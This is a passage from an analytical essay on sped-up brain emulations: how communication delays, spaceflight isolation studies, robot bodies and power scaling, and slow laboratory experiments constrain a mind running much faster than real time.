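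The longest test was Mars-500, in which six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. They could contact the outside only by email or video message, with delays of up to 20 minutes (*Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*). Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) gave the men weekly questionnaires and reported the results in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*. Average mood stayed good, but one man reported some symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, and another developed lasting insomnia. Only two of the six showed no disturbed behaviour or distress.

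The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 with one another. It is unclear whether the delay caused this difference, because two men accounted for 85 per cent of the reports, conflicts peaked during the simulated landing, and no second crew lived in the same conditions with normal communication.

In interviews by Karasinski and colleagues, crews and researchers said people adapted to growing delays by switching from voice and video to text. Their messages became longer, more carefully worded and, over time, less frequent. Crews relied more on each other and enjoyed having fewer distractions and less supervision, though some people were severely lonely. Crew members missed hearing voices and treasured recordings from home.

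### How far the comparison holds

A signal delay of D seconds each way adds 2D seconds to the wait for a reply. If a biological person takes one second to answer, an emulation running s times faster than real time experiences a wait of s seconds. The two waits are equal when s is about 2D.

| Experiment | One-way delay | Speedup with the same wait |
|---|---|---|
| Family video calls | 4–12 seconds | 8–24 |
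| Tasks on the space station | 50 seconds | 100 |
| Designing a well on Mars | 60 or 180 seconds | 120 or 360 |
| Mock flights to Mars | up to 20 minutes | up to 2,400 |

An emulation at s = 10 would wait about as long for a reply as someone on a call to the Moon, and one at s = 1,000 about as long as someone on a mission to Mars. Longer messages make the emulation's wait worse by comparison, because it has to wait while the person speaks every word, whereas a spoken message from Mars arrives late but plays at its normal length. If both sides send one-minute messages, an emulation at s = 20 waits as long as the Mars-500 crew did at the maximum delay. At s = 1,000,000, the wait for a one-second reply is far longer than any delay in these experiments.

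*Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (2025), a study plan by Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues, warns against applying results from Mars-like delays to the much shorter delays near the Moon, because people work differently in the two cases. Ground staff can still guide a spacewalk when messages take a few seconds, but not when they take several minutes. A result extrapolated from a 20-minute delay to an 11-day one deserves even less trust.

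Astronauts and mission controllers wait for each other, but when a fast emulation talks with a person, only the emulation waits, because it answers the person almost at once. Diamond and colleagues' results for mission controllers therefore have little bearing on the person's side, where the likelier problem is too many messages. Time pressure, the largest effect of delay that Karasinski and colleagues found, would also fall mostly on the person, because the emulation would have plenty of time to reply.

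The two sides would also age at different rates. At s = 1,000, an emulation could live through the 520 days of Mars-500 in 12.5 calendar hours. A crew returning from Mars would be a year and a half older, and so would everyone at home. The emulation would return to its family on the day it left, and they would have little news to share because only hours had passed for them.

*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* describes a psychological "detachment" from Earth that can make isolated crews resist advice from mission control. A group of emulations would have decades to become detached. Hanson told io9 that the cultures of emulations running at different speeds would quickly diverge.

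In some respects the emulations would be better off than astronauts. If someone paid for the hardware, they could live in a city with thousands of others instead of a sealed chamber with five. They could also change how fast they experience time, which no astronaut can do.

### Pausing and slowing down

The simplest way to spare the emulation a wait is to pause it after it sends a message and restart it when the reply is ready, so that it notices no gap. This requires digital hardware, since analog circuits like those of BrainScaleS-2 can't be paused. The time spent paused still counts towards the length of any project.

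An emulation that pauses during a telephone call also misses time with its fast friends. If the call lasts an hour, friends who stay at s = 1,000 live through 42 days, and at s = 1,000,000 they live through 114 years. Pausing the whole group would keep everyone together, but one member's call home would then stop everybody's work.

Slowing down to s = 1 takes the emulation away from its friends for just as long, but it lets the emulation and the person interrupt each other, laugh at the same moment and read each other's faces. It also makes the virtual body and surroundings much easier to simulate.

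Slowing an emulation down may not free much hardware. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an emulation at half speed needs about half the computing power but just as much memory. But Hanson calculated from estimates of the two costs that slowing down would keep saving money until an emulation ran at about one ten-billionth of human speed.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points to a much earlier limit. It estimates that a running emulation has to keep 3 to 5 petabytes in memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and that at real time this already determines how many processors it needs. The type of memory probably explains part of the difference. Hard disks could hold the state of an extremely slow brain, but they couldn't supply the data fast enough for one at normal speed. An emulation that slowed from 1,000 times real time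 to real time would free most of its computing power but still need thousands of processors for their memory. A paused emulation could be moved to disk, which would free all of them.

Anders Sandberg has argued that emulations need access to real-time interaction to enjoy human rights, since most rights depend on dealing with other people and institutions. Hanson, who quotes the argument in *Random Rights Are Bad*, objects that a right to real-time interaction would make some lives too expensive to offer. He gives the example of an emulation that can only afford to run a thousand times slower than a person, and would cost about a thousand times as much to run at normal speed. He also compares the proposal to forbidding people to live in remote places.

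The objection is weaker for fast emulations, because slowing them to real time would reduce the computing power they need. And, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, a right that its holder can waive doesn't force anybody to use it. For a fast emulation, the main drawback would be lost work, and the objection would probably come from its employer.

### Bringing the slower partner up to speed

When both partners are emulations, the slower one can move to faster hardware. The operators pause it, copy its state to the new machine, give it a body and a room that run at the higher speed, and start it again. Afterwards they move it back.

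If one emulation has to change speed for a meeting, speeding up the slower one is usually much better than slowing down the faster one. An hour's meeting at s = 1,000 takes 3.6 seconds of physical time, so a visitor who normally runs at s = 1 would be away from its friends for only those few seconds.

The move could take longer than the meeting. Copying 3 petabytes at a terabyte per second takes 50 minutes, during which the host at s = 1,000 waits 35 subjective days. Operators could shorten this by sending most of the data while the visitor is still running, then pausing the visitor to send only what has changed, as server operators already do with running programs. They would also need to keep fast hardware free for visitors. A biological person could not be moved this way.

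### Sending a slow copy

An emulation can also stay with other fast emulations and send a copy to talk to the person. The copy starts with the same memories and runs at s = 1. After an hour's conversation, it has one hour of new memories, while the original, running at s = 1,000, has about 42 days' worth. Nobody knows how to merge two sets of memories into one brain, so the copy would have to report back in writing or with a recording.

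Hanson expects emulations to routinely use short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. He thinks most emulations would see a spur that ended as a part of themselves they had chosen not to remember. Some would disagree, and a copy might change its mind during the conversation. He suggests letting spurs retire at a very slow speed instead. This would take little computing, but each spur would still need storage for a whole brain.

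The arrangement is strange for the other person too. Suppose the emulation's sister telephones once a week. If the emulation makes a new copy for each call, she talks each time to someone 19 years older, who remembers the last call only as a report he received long ago. If it keeps one slow copy running permanently, she has a brother who remembers every call and ages at the same rate as she does. But he is no longer the same person as the emulation living at s = 1,000, and within a few months the two may have very little in common.

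### Writing letters

An emulation can communicate by letter without changing speed or making copies. It puts everything into one long message, including the follow-up questions it would ask after a yes or a no, and does something else while it waits for a reply. Spaceflight research suggests that people can learn to do this well. Among the experiments Karasinski and colleagues reviewed, crews trained to keep track of separate threads and the order of messages rated their delayed exchanges with mission control about as effective as those on days without a delay. Untrained crews gave much lower ratings.

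The limit is how much a person can read. A 5,000-word letter takes about 20 minutes to read, and if answering it takes another 20, an emulation at s = 1,000 waits four subjective weeks for the reply. If it meanwhile wrote 1,000 words an hour for eight hours of each subjective day, it would produce 8 million words per calendar day. A person reading for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through 120,000 words, or 1.5 per cent of that output.

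Letters also go out of date, especially for the emulation. Crews in one NASA simulation ignored messages from mission control that were only minutes old because they no longer applied to what the crews were doing. Crews also missed hearing voices, so a recorded message would often mean more to a lonely emulation than a longer text. The emulation would wait 17 hours for one minute of speech from home, but it could play the recording as often as it liked.

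### Common speeds

All these remedies have drawbacks, so emulations have good reason to run at the same speed as the people they talk to most. Hanson expects them to cluster at a few common speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below. If the slowest group ran at human speed, the others would run at about 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 times that speed. He expects cities to divide into districts by speed and faster groups to have higher status, making speed a kind of social class.

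Conversation can work across a speed difference of up to about a factor of eight. If someone in the next slower group hesitated for one second, the wait would feel like eight seconds, the same extra wait as in Dev and colleagues' calls with a four-second delay each way. Their participants found those calls worse than normal ones but mostly tolerated them. To someone two groups faster, the same hesitation would feel like 64 seconds, so writing would work better.

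Faster groups would also have fewer potential friends. Under the distance rule, a neighbourhood's radius is proportional to 1/s, so its area is proportional to 1/s². If each emulation needs hardware in proportion to its speed, and a square kilometre holds a fixed amount of hardware, the number of neighbours within reach is proportional to 1/s³. Each eightfold increase in speed would therefore divide that number by 512. A large city could still provide enough potential friends after several such increases, but building and powering it would be a prerequisite.

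A fast group that depends on people would probably keep a few members at or near human speed to deal with them. These members could read what their fast colleagues had written and pass on the few pages worth a person's time, though they would lose touch with those colleagues. They couldn't shorten the group's wait for a reply, because a person would still take a second to answer.

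## Giving a fast mind a physical body

An emulation that works only with text, numbers or software may never need a physical body. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, thought crude fingers and eyes or ears would be enough for an emulation to write novels or do mathematics. But he also expected physical work to remain a large part of useful work for a long time, and tasks such as mending a real pipe can't be done in a simulation. To do such work at its own pace, an emulation would need a body that moves s times faster than a person's.

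### A human-sized robot in slow motion

The simplest body to provide is a human-sized robot that moves at human speed. To an emulation at s = 1,000, a half-second reach for a cup would seem to take more than eight minutes. The video game *SUPERHOT* gives some idea of the experience, because its enemies and bullets move only while the player moves. A player can study a bullet in mid-air for as long as they like before deciding which way to step. The emulation would have almost as much time to decide, but its robot would still step aside at human speed.

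The extra time helps most when something unexpected happens. A person needs about 0.2 seconds to react when a mug slides off a table, and by then a mug falling one metre has only 0.25 seconds left before it lands. An emulation at s = 1,000 reacts in 0.2 milliseconds, so its robot has nearly the whole 0.45 seconds to catch the mug. In the passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom's fast mind orders a replacement teacup while the old one is still falling, but it could probably catch the old one if it had a robot close enough.

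The emulation could also practise the catch first in a virtual copy of the room. If each attempt lasts a subjective second, it could make 100 attempts during the first tenth of a second of the fall, provided the simulated world also runs at 1,000 times real time. With today's v of about 10 for a rigid body, it would have time for only one attempt.

During slower work, the emulation could watch every movement closely and correct a hand that was two millimetres off course long before it reached the cup. It could also look after many robots at once. At s = 1,000, it could give each of 1,000 robots one subjective second of attention per real second, though it would have to switch between them constantly. A thousand emulations running at human speed could each concentrate on one job, and would need about as much computing power in total but far more memory. Hanson (1992) remarks in *Lillipution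 Uploads* that a million slower minds might often be more useful than one extremely fast one.

None of this makes the movements themselves faster. A thousand robots can work on a thousand walls at once, but the bricks in each wall still have to be laid one course after another.

Direct control would also feel wrong, because an emulated brain expects its arm to respond within a fraction of a second and this arm would seem to take minutes. The emulation could instead work out a movement in a virtual body, send it to an ordinary robot controller, and step in only if something went wrong. For delicate work that depends on touch, slowing down to s = 1 would probably work better.

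No robot can carry the 10,000 or more graphics processors that one emulation might need, so the emulation would run elsewhere and control the robot remotely. Hanson suggested this in 1994 as a compromise between tiny bodies and virtual reality. Distance matters little here, because a signal to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back takes about 10 milliseconds through optical fibre, or about 2 per cent of the time the mug takes to fall. The emulation would experience this delay as ten seconds.

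### The power needed to move faster

The other possibility is to build a robot that moves faster. Suppose a part of mass m starts from rest and covers a distance x in a time τ with constant acceleration. Its final speed is 2x/τ, twice the average, so its kinetic energy is 2mx²/τ². Dividing by the time gives the average power, which is the formula in Schreiber's thesis:

P = 2mx² / τ³

A body that makes the same movement s times as fast needs s³ times the power, because the movement takes s² times the energy and the body has only 1/s of the time to deliver it.

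Schreiber used the formula to plan a robot for the BrainScaleS-2 chip. Neurons typically fire 10 to 100 times a second, so the quickest movements they control take roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds. The chip runs 1,000 times faster, which shortens this to 10 to 100 microseconds. Schreiber assumed the robot would have to move a 3-gram sensor one millimetre.

| Time allowed | Time on the neurons' clock | Average power | Acceleration |
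|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µs | 10 ms | 6 megawatts | 20 million m/s² |
| 100 µs | 100 ms | 6 kilowatts | 200,000 m/s² |
| 500 µs | half a second | 48 watts | 8,000 m/s² |

An ordinary laboratory power supply can deliver 48 watts, but half a second of subjective time is slow for a movement of one millimetre. According to the formula, τ is proportional to x^(2/3) at a fixed power, so halving the distance would cut the time only from 500 microseconds to about 315, not to a quarter as Schreiber says.

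A human-sized arm is much heavier and moves much further. The next table is for a 2-kilogram arm and hand moving half a metre, which a person might do in half a second.

| | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the reach | 0.5 s | 50 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.5 µs |
| Final speed | 2 m/s | 20 m/s | 2 km/s | 2,000 km/s |
| Energy | 4 joules | 400 joules | 4 megajoules | 4 terajoules |
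| Average power | 8 watts | 8 kilowatts | 8 gigawatts | 8 × 10^18 watts |

At s = 10, the reach is difficult but possible. A professional baseball pitcher's hand moves about twice as fast as the robot's would, though a pitcher cannot keep throwing all day. Standing near the robot would be dangerous, because its hand would hit a bystander as hard as a 2-kilogram weight dropped from 20 metres.

At s = 1,000, reaching for a cup takes about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT releases, and supplying it fast enough would require the output of roughly eight large nuclear reactors. The arm would also break. A half-metre steel bar accelerated that quickly from one end would have to withstand a stress of about 16 gigapascals, several times the limit of the strongest steels. At s = 1,000,000, the reach takes as much energy as a small nuclear bomb releases, and it would be over before a push at the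 shoulder, travelling through the arm at the speed of sound, reached the hand.

Lighter materials and better motors would not change these conclusions much. Halving the arm's mass halves the power needed to move it at a given speed. But because power rises with the cube of speed, the lighter arm could move only 26 per cent faster on the original power (the cube root of 2 is 1.26).

### Shrinking the body

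*Superintelligence 5* lists a very small body as one of the remedies for a world that seems slow to a fast mind. It would help because small things vibrate and swing faster than large ones made of the same material. The natural frequency of a springy part is proportional to √(k/m), where k is its stiffness and m its mass. Making every length s times smaller divides the stiffness by s and the mass by s³, so the frequency rises by a factor of s.

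Hanson used this relation in 1992 to match bodies to fast minds. He started with a person six feet tall and assumed that movement time is proportional to height. A body 6.8 millimetres tall would then move about 266 times faster than a person, and a body for s = 1,000 would be 1.8 millimetres tall. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson likewise gives emulations at that speed a body about a millimetre tall.

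Shrinking the body also solves the power problem. If m, x and τ in Schreiber's formula are the values for a human-sized body, the smaller one needs

2 (m/s³) (x/s)² / (τ/s)³ = P/s²

Total power falls by a factor of s² and mass by a factor of s³, so the power per kilogram rises by a factor of s. The human arm in the table above needs 4 watts per kilogram, so an arm a thousandth as long, moving a thousand times as often, needs 4 kilowatts per kilogram. Good electric-car motors deliver about that much, although nobody has made one small enough to fit in an arm half a millimetre long. The hand still moves at 2 metres per second and the stress in the arm doesn't change, so ordinary materials are strong enough.

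| | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the matching body | 18 cm | 1.8 mm | 1.8 µm |
| Mass | 70 g | 70 µg | 0.07 pg |
| Heaviest object it can lift | 700 g | 70 mg | 70 ng |
| Gravity, as the emulation feels it | 1/10 of normal | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Fastest possible walk | 0.9 m/s | 9 cm/s | 3 mm/s |

The table assumes a 70-kilogram person who can lift their own weight. At s = 10, the matching body is the size of a doll, and engineers could probably build one. At s = 1,000,000, it is the size of a bacterium. A human shape would be useless at that size because water would feel thicker than syrup and collisions with molecules would push the body around.

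Animals follow the trend up to a point. Schreiber notes that a blue whale's swimming strokes take several seconds, while some midges beat their wings up to 1,000 times a second. *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?* raises the possibility that smaller animals generally experience more per second, partly because their eyes pass on information faster. But nerves don't speed up in proportion to size. A fruit fly is slightly larger than the body Hanson proposes for s = 1,000, yet flies shown a swatter took about 200 milliseconds to react, then moved their legs and wings within a few tens of milliseconds. Midges get around this limit with muscles that stretch and recoil, so each wingbeat doesn't need its own nerve signal. An emulation in a fly-sized body would have the fast nerves that flies lack, but would still need artificial muscles fast enough to match.

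### Life at two millimetres

Gravity stays the same when the body is scaled down, so anything the emulation drops still falls 1.2 metres in half a second. For a body 1.8 millimetres tall with a mind at s = 1,000, that is a fall of several hundred times its own height, lasting more than eight subjective minutes. Gravity is s times weaker when measured in body lengths and subjective seconds, and a tool dropped from waist height would take about 14 subjective seconds to reach the floor.

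This makes walking slow. A walker's hip moves in an arc over the foot on the ground, and gravity has to supply the acceleration v²/L that keeps it on that arc, where v is here the walking speed and L the length of the leg. The walker therefore leaves the ground if v exceeds

v_max = √(gL)

A person with 90-centimetre legs can walk at up to about 3 metres per second. A body a thousandth the size can walk at only 9 centimetres per second, but it would need to reach 1.4 metres per second for a mind running 1,000 times faster to experience an ordinary stroll. Shrinking a body by a factor of s therefore raises its top walking speed, in body lengths per second, only by √s, or about 32 times at s = 1,000. Crossing a five-metre room on foot would take 53 seconds, which the emulation would experience as nearly 15 hours.

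Other ways of moving could be quicker. Without air resistance, the legs could throw the body 40 centimetres into the air, and the jump would last over nine subjective minutes. Sticky feet, like an ant's, would hold the body down so that it could run. Wings would help too, but crossing the room at 1.4 metres per second would still take a subjective hour.

Hanson mentions that winds would seem stronger. Wind force depends on surface area, while the weight that resists it depends on volume, so a draught of one metre per second would push this body as hard, relative to its weight, as a gale of 32 metres per second pushes a person. Water would be awkward to handle because surface tension is stronger than gravity at this scale. For example, a cup a tenth of a millimetre wide could be turned upside down without spilling.

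In 1994 Hanson also expected poorer eyesight and higher-pitched voices. Light passing through a small opening spreads by an angle of roughly 1.22 λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the opening. A pupil 3 micrometres wide would blur everything finer than about 13 degrees, which is more than 20 times the width of the full moon. It would also admit a million times less light per second than a human eye, and each glance would be a thousand times shorter. An emulation in such a body would need larger cameras placed around it. Its speech would be ultrasound, and the highest-pitched consonants, at several million cycles a second, would fade within about a centimetre.

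The most serious limitation is strength. A body 1.8 millimetres tall could lift about 70 milligrams, so picking up a 300-gram mug would take more than 4,000 of them. They still couldn't move it quickly, because carrying it half a metre in half a millisecond would take over a gigawatt, however many bodies carried it. The small body can't pull a lever, turn a full-sized screw, open a door or carry a standard test tube across a laboratory at the speed of its thoughts.

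An emulation with a tiny body therefore has an advantage only when it works on small things. It could place components on a circuit board, repair other tiny machines, or move single drops and cells under a microscope. Each step could take a thousandth of the time a person's hand would need at human scale, except where a process such as cell growth sets its own pace. If the emulation wanted a house, it would do much better to build one sized for its own body. Hanson similarly expects emulations at s = 1,000 to make most of their goods very locally, because physical transport even across a city would seem very slow to them.

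### Fitting a brain into the head

Hanson's small people carried their brains in their heads. His 1992 calculation filled half of the skull with memory and half with processors, using Eric Drexler's designs for mechanical computers with molecule-sized parts. In those designs, one bit of memory took up 40 cubic nanometres, and a processor that carried out a billion instructions a second fitted in a cube 400 nanometres on a side. The amount of memory determined the size of the head, and with 10^15 bits the body came out at 6.8 millimetres.

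Whether an emulation could control a body that moves 266 times faster than a person depends on how much computing the emulation needs. Hanson's processors could supply about 6 × 10^17 instructions a second. If a brain at normal speed needed 10^15, they could run it about 640 times faster than real time, which is more than enough. If it needed the 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for spiking neurons, the mind would run at about 0.6 times real time, far too slow to control such a body.

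A smaller body for s = 1,000 would have even less room for memory. If the body were 1.8 millimetres tall, half of its skull could hold about 2.3 terabytes of Drexler's memory, less than a thousandth of the 3 to 5 petabytes estimated in the 2026 memo.

Heat is a further problem, because a faster mind needs more computing power while its smaller body has less skin to lose the heat through. Hanson put the heat output of the brain at up to 56 watts in 1992 and at about 16 watts in 1994, and joked that in air such a person would "glow like Tinkerbell". The skin of a 7-millimetre body covers about 25 square millimetres, and would have to be at about 1,550 °C to lose 16 watts by radiation alone. Hanson suggested living underwater to keep cool, but even there the water next to the skin might boil. Heat from movement does not add to the problem, because its power per unit of skin area stays the same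 when the whole body shrinks.

It makes more sense to leave the brain in a data centre and control the small body by radio. At s = 1,000, a signal has about 10 microseconds to get from the spinal cord to the calf, and radio waves travel 3 kilometres in that time. The electronics would take up some of those microseconds, so the body could work in any building within a kilometre or two of its brain.

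### A robot for accelerated neurons

The Heidelberg group has built a robot for neurons running at s = 1,000. They called it the PlayPen, after a machine in a Greg Egan short story through which the inhabitants of an accelerated simulation act on the physical world. The robot moves a light sensor over an illuminated surface, and the neurons control where the sensor goes. Schreiber and colleagues say they had to make the moving parts as light and simple as possible to reach the necessary speed.

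Schreiber first looked for a motor that could reach the 8,000 m/s² in the easiest of the three cases above.

| Device | Acceleration, m/s² |
|---|---|
| Wheeled robot for sumo contests, held to the floor by magnets | 100–400 |
| Miniature three-motor arm driven by piezoelectric crystals (2018) | 215 |
| Arm of a hard-disk drive | at least 3,000 |
| Wing of a flying micro-robot (2019) | about 4,000 |

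The micro-robot's wing moved about a millimetre back and forth 500 times a second. A 1.8-millimetre body making a scaled-down reach of half a millimetre in half a millisecond would also need 4,000 m/s², so at least one device has already shown the required acceleration. However, the wing gets its speed by vibrating at its natural frequency, which suits flapping but not reaching. The actuators in these flying robots also weigh only about 100 milligrams and are too light to carry the PlayPen's sensor.

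Schreiber therefore used hard-disk drives, which are cheap and easy to get. In a hard disk, a pivoting arm carries the reading head across the spinning disk. A coil at the back of the arm sits between permanent magnets, and when current flows through it, the magnetic field pushes the arm sideways with a force proportional to the current. The PlayPen joins two of these arms with light rods so that they can move the sensor in two dimensions. Each spike from a motor neuron switches on the current for a few microseconds, and more frequent spikes push the arm harder, much as in a living muscle.

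In a first test on a prototype, three neurons followed the edge of a shadow by swinging one arm back and forth across it. Each cycle took about 13 milliseconds, or 13 seconds for the neurons. Malte Prinzler, a student in the group, then used a network of 26 neurons to find the brightest spot above a lamp. The prototype had only one light sensor, so the network couldn't detect which direction was brighter. It had to compare changes in brightness with its own movements, and circled the brightest point. It could also follow a torch that somebody moved underneath.

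The second version, PlayPen-2, has three light sensors side by side, so it can detect the direction directly. The sensor head and its rods weigh 4.6 grams. Four motor neurons were enough, one for each direction of each arm, with 12 adjustable connections between the sensors and the neurons. In one test, control software pushed the head into a corner and then gave the neurons control for 150 milliseconds, which is two and a half minutes in the neurons' accelerated time. They moved the head quickly to the bright area, overshot a little and then settled.

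Schreiber next used artificial evolution to improve the 12 connections. The program tried 50 sets of connections in each of 100 generations and tested each set from four starting positions, for 20,000 trials in total. When evolution began with values chosen by hand, the robot kept settling slightly away from the brightest spot. When it began with random values, the robot found the centre within about 20 generations.

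All 20,000 trials took 2.5 hours. Schreiber says they would have taken three months at biological speed, but this estimate multiplies the whole 2.5 hours by 1,000, including the time spent resetting the robot and exchanging data. If the neurons had control for about 150 milliseconds per trial, as in the earlier test, they were active for 50 minutes in total, or 35 days at biological speed. Either way, the gain is large, and it was achieved with physical objects and forces.

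### Where the PlayPen fell behind

The robot was still much slower than its neurons. PlayPen-2 reached an acceleration of about 1,000 m/s², a third of what a bare hard-disk arm can reach, because its arms also had to move the sensor and rods. At that acceleration, moving one millimetre from rest takes 1.4 milliseconds, or 1.4 seconds in the neurons' sped-up time. Moving the same distance in 100 microseconds would require about 9 kilowatts. Corrections to the sensor's position took around 10 milliseconds, which Schreiber estimates is 10 to 100 times too slow for a limb at this speedup.

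The senses lagged too. An electronic circuit measured the light 100,000 times a second, but the small processor that turned the measurements into spike rates updated the rates only every 500 microseconds, so the neurons got new information about twice per second of their own time. A person who saw the world at two pictures a second could walk carefully through a room but not catch a ball. A faster processor could fix this fairly easily, whereas speeding up the arms is harder because the power they need rises with the cube of the speed.

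Schreiber suggests thinking of the sensor as a whole animal moving through its surroundings, rather than as a hand. Ten seconds is a long time for a finger movement but not for a walk to a brighter place. This is reasonable for navigation experiments with the robot, but it doesn't help an emulation that wants to use its hands.

A better remedy is to move less mass. Schreiber proposes fixing the sensors in place and using two small mirrors to choose which part of the surface they see. Beams of light or electrons could similarly replace some hand tools, since a machine can steer them without moving anything heavy. An emulation could cut or mark a surface with a laser faster than any arm could with a knife, as long as the laser was powerful enough to cut at that speed.

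### Controlling an electric motor

In 2024, two members of the Heidelberg group gave BrainScaleS-2 a faster connection to physical devices. A spike can leave the chip, pass through the new interface and return in about 1.2 microseconds, equivalent to 1.2 milliseconds of biological time. The interface can carry 1.5 million spikes a second in each direction.

They demonstrated it with a small brushless motor, a type that turns only if a controller switches the current between its coils at the right moments:

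1. A magnetic sensor measures the angle of the motor's shaft.
2. A microcontroller converts the angle into spikes on one of 256 input channels.
3. Six neurons on the chip respond to the spikes.
4. A second microcontroller uses the neurons' spikes to switch six transistors, which send current through the coils.
5. The shaft turns, and the sensor measures a new angle.

The researchers recorded what a conventional controller did at each angle, then trained the connections between the input channels and the six neurons to imitate it. The trained network kept the motor turning with a small propeller attached.

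This is a complete loop between accelerated neurons and a moving object, but the object was slow. The motor's rated speed is 205 revolutions a minute, so one turn takes 0.29 seconds, or almost five minutes for the neurons. A motor of this design needs 42 switching steps per turn, so each step lasts about seven seconds for the neurons. The 1.2-microsecond round trip excludes the sensor and the two microcontrollers, so the full loop took longer. The experiment shows that spikes can get in and out of the chip quickly enough for s = 1,000, but it barely tests whether accelerated neurons can control an object that moves at a speed matching their own.

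Rotating machines would be good candidates for such a test. An arm needs power to start and stop with every movement, but a wheel that is already spinning needs it only to overcome friction and do its work. Some dentists' drills turn at 400,000 revolutions a minute. To an emulation at s = 1,000, such a drill would seem to turn at 400 revolutions a minute, slower than an ordinary electric screwdriver at full speed.

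## Waiting for experiments

A fast robot can fill a culture dish sooner than a person can, but most human cells in the dish still take about a day to divide. At s = 1,000, an emulation waits 2.7 subjective years to see one division. Writers on AI have argued since at least 2008 about how much such delays would hold back a very fast or very clever mind, and most of their arguments apply to emulations too.

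### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, set out the sceptical case in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He uses the title word to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. The essay criticises a forecast in which a smarter-than-human AI within hours works out how to design proteins, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly imagines such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

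The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can discover how a cell ages just by reading the scientific literature, however cleverly, because the literature doesn't contain all the necessary facts.
2. Only experiments can supply the missing facts.
3. Many experiments take calendar time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own rate, and particle physicists can't learn anything new until somebody has built a collider.
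4. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, at the real cells' pace.

Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science. He denies only that discoveries would be instant, and he is surely right. But he never estimates how many experiments a cure for ageing would take, or how many would have to run in sequence. If each round of experiments took a year, a fast mind could finish three rounds in little more than three years, but 50 rounds would take it at least 50 years. Kelly expects "many generations of experiments on living organisms", which is a guess about biology that his argument doesn't support.

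### The case for faster experiments

A long reply, *Think Twice* (2013), divides the dispute into two questions: how much evidence a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than they do now.

On the first question, *Think Twice* lists inventions that came centuries after people had the means to make them. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and microscopes are far younger. The paper also describes an experiment in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. It suggests that a better mind might need only ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand.

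The balloon is a good example because the idea seems to have been what was missing. The portrait is a weaker example. People needed so few pixels because they had seen Napoleon's picture many times, and a scientist facing an unknown disease has no such memory.

On the second question, *Think Twice* proposes running experiments faster, making them smaller, running many at once and choosing the most useful ones first. For example, instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a researcher could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber, and do it thousands of times in the time one ordinary drop takes. An object falls a height H in

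t = √(2H/g)

so a drop from the 56-metre tower lasts 3.4 seconds and a drop of one millimetre lasts 14 milliseconds. That allows about 240 drops, and the chamber would have to be only a hundredth of a millimetre high to allow 2,400. Still, the gain is real, because gravity follows the same law at both heights. Biology seldom offers such a bargain. An experiment on ten cells uses less material than one on a million, but the ten cells don't age any sooner.

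*Think Twice* gives two answers to Kelly's point about slow cells. Researchers might build chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes and run faster. They might also learn to repair the damage of ageing without fully understanding it, so they would need fewer facts. The second answer is stronger, although researchers would still have to find out whether the repairs last.

The reply goes too far when it suggests that a superintelligence might schedule its work in microseconds. A superintelligence can run fewer experiments and shorten some of them, but the project still lasts at least as long as the slowest essential experiment.

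### What a fast mind can work around

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, takes a position between the two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would limit it. He lists five things:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
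- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and extra intelligence helps only slightly.
- **Human rules and habits.** Clinical trials, for instance, have legal requirements.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei thinks only the last is absolute. Given time, a clever mind could learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build a better instrument to collect the missing data, or improve trials. He also argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took some 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks this suggests that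 talent was scarcer than laboratory time.

He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make biology at least ten times faster, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one. Both would mean going at least 100 times faster, but the distinction makes sense if each round of experiments takes a fixed time. Ten years would allow many rounds, each with a huge number of experiments running side by side, whereas one year may allow only a few. In the terms used for simulated worlds, running experiments in parallel raises the throughput of science without reducing its latency.

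Amodei offers all this as informed guesswork, and he did not calculate his ten-fold figure. His list is still more useful than Kelly's argument or the reply to it, because it distinguishes the limits that effort can overcome from the rest.

### What sets the pace

For an emulation, the simplest way to sort work is by what it waits for:

| Pace-setter | Examples | What a faster mind changes |
|---|---|---|
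| Reasoning | Proofs, designs, interpreting results | Takes 1/s of the calendar time |
| Computation | Simulations, training neural networks | Only the time between runs |
| Handling and measuring | Pipetting, building apparatus, taking readings | The planning, and the control of faster machines |
| Natural processes | Cell growth, chemical reactions, ageing, disease | The choice of process, but not its speed |

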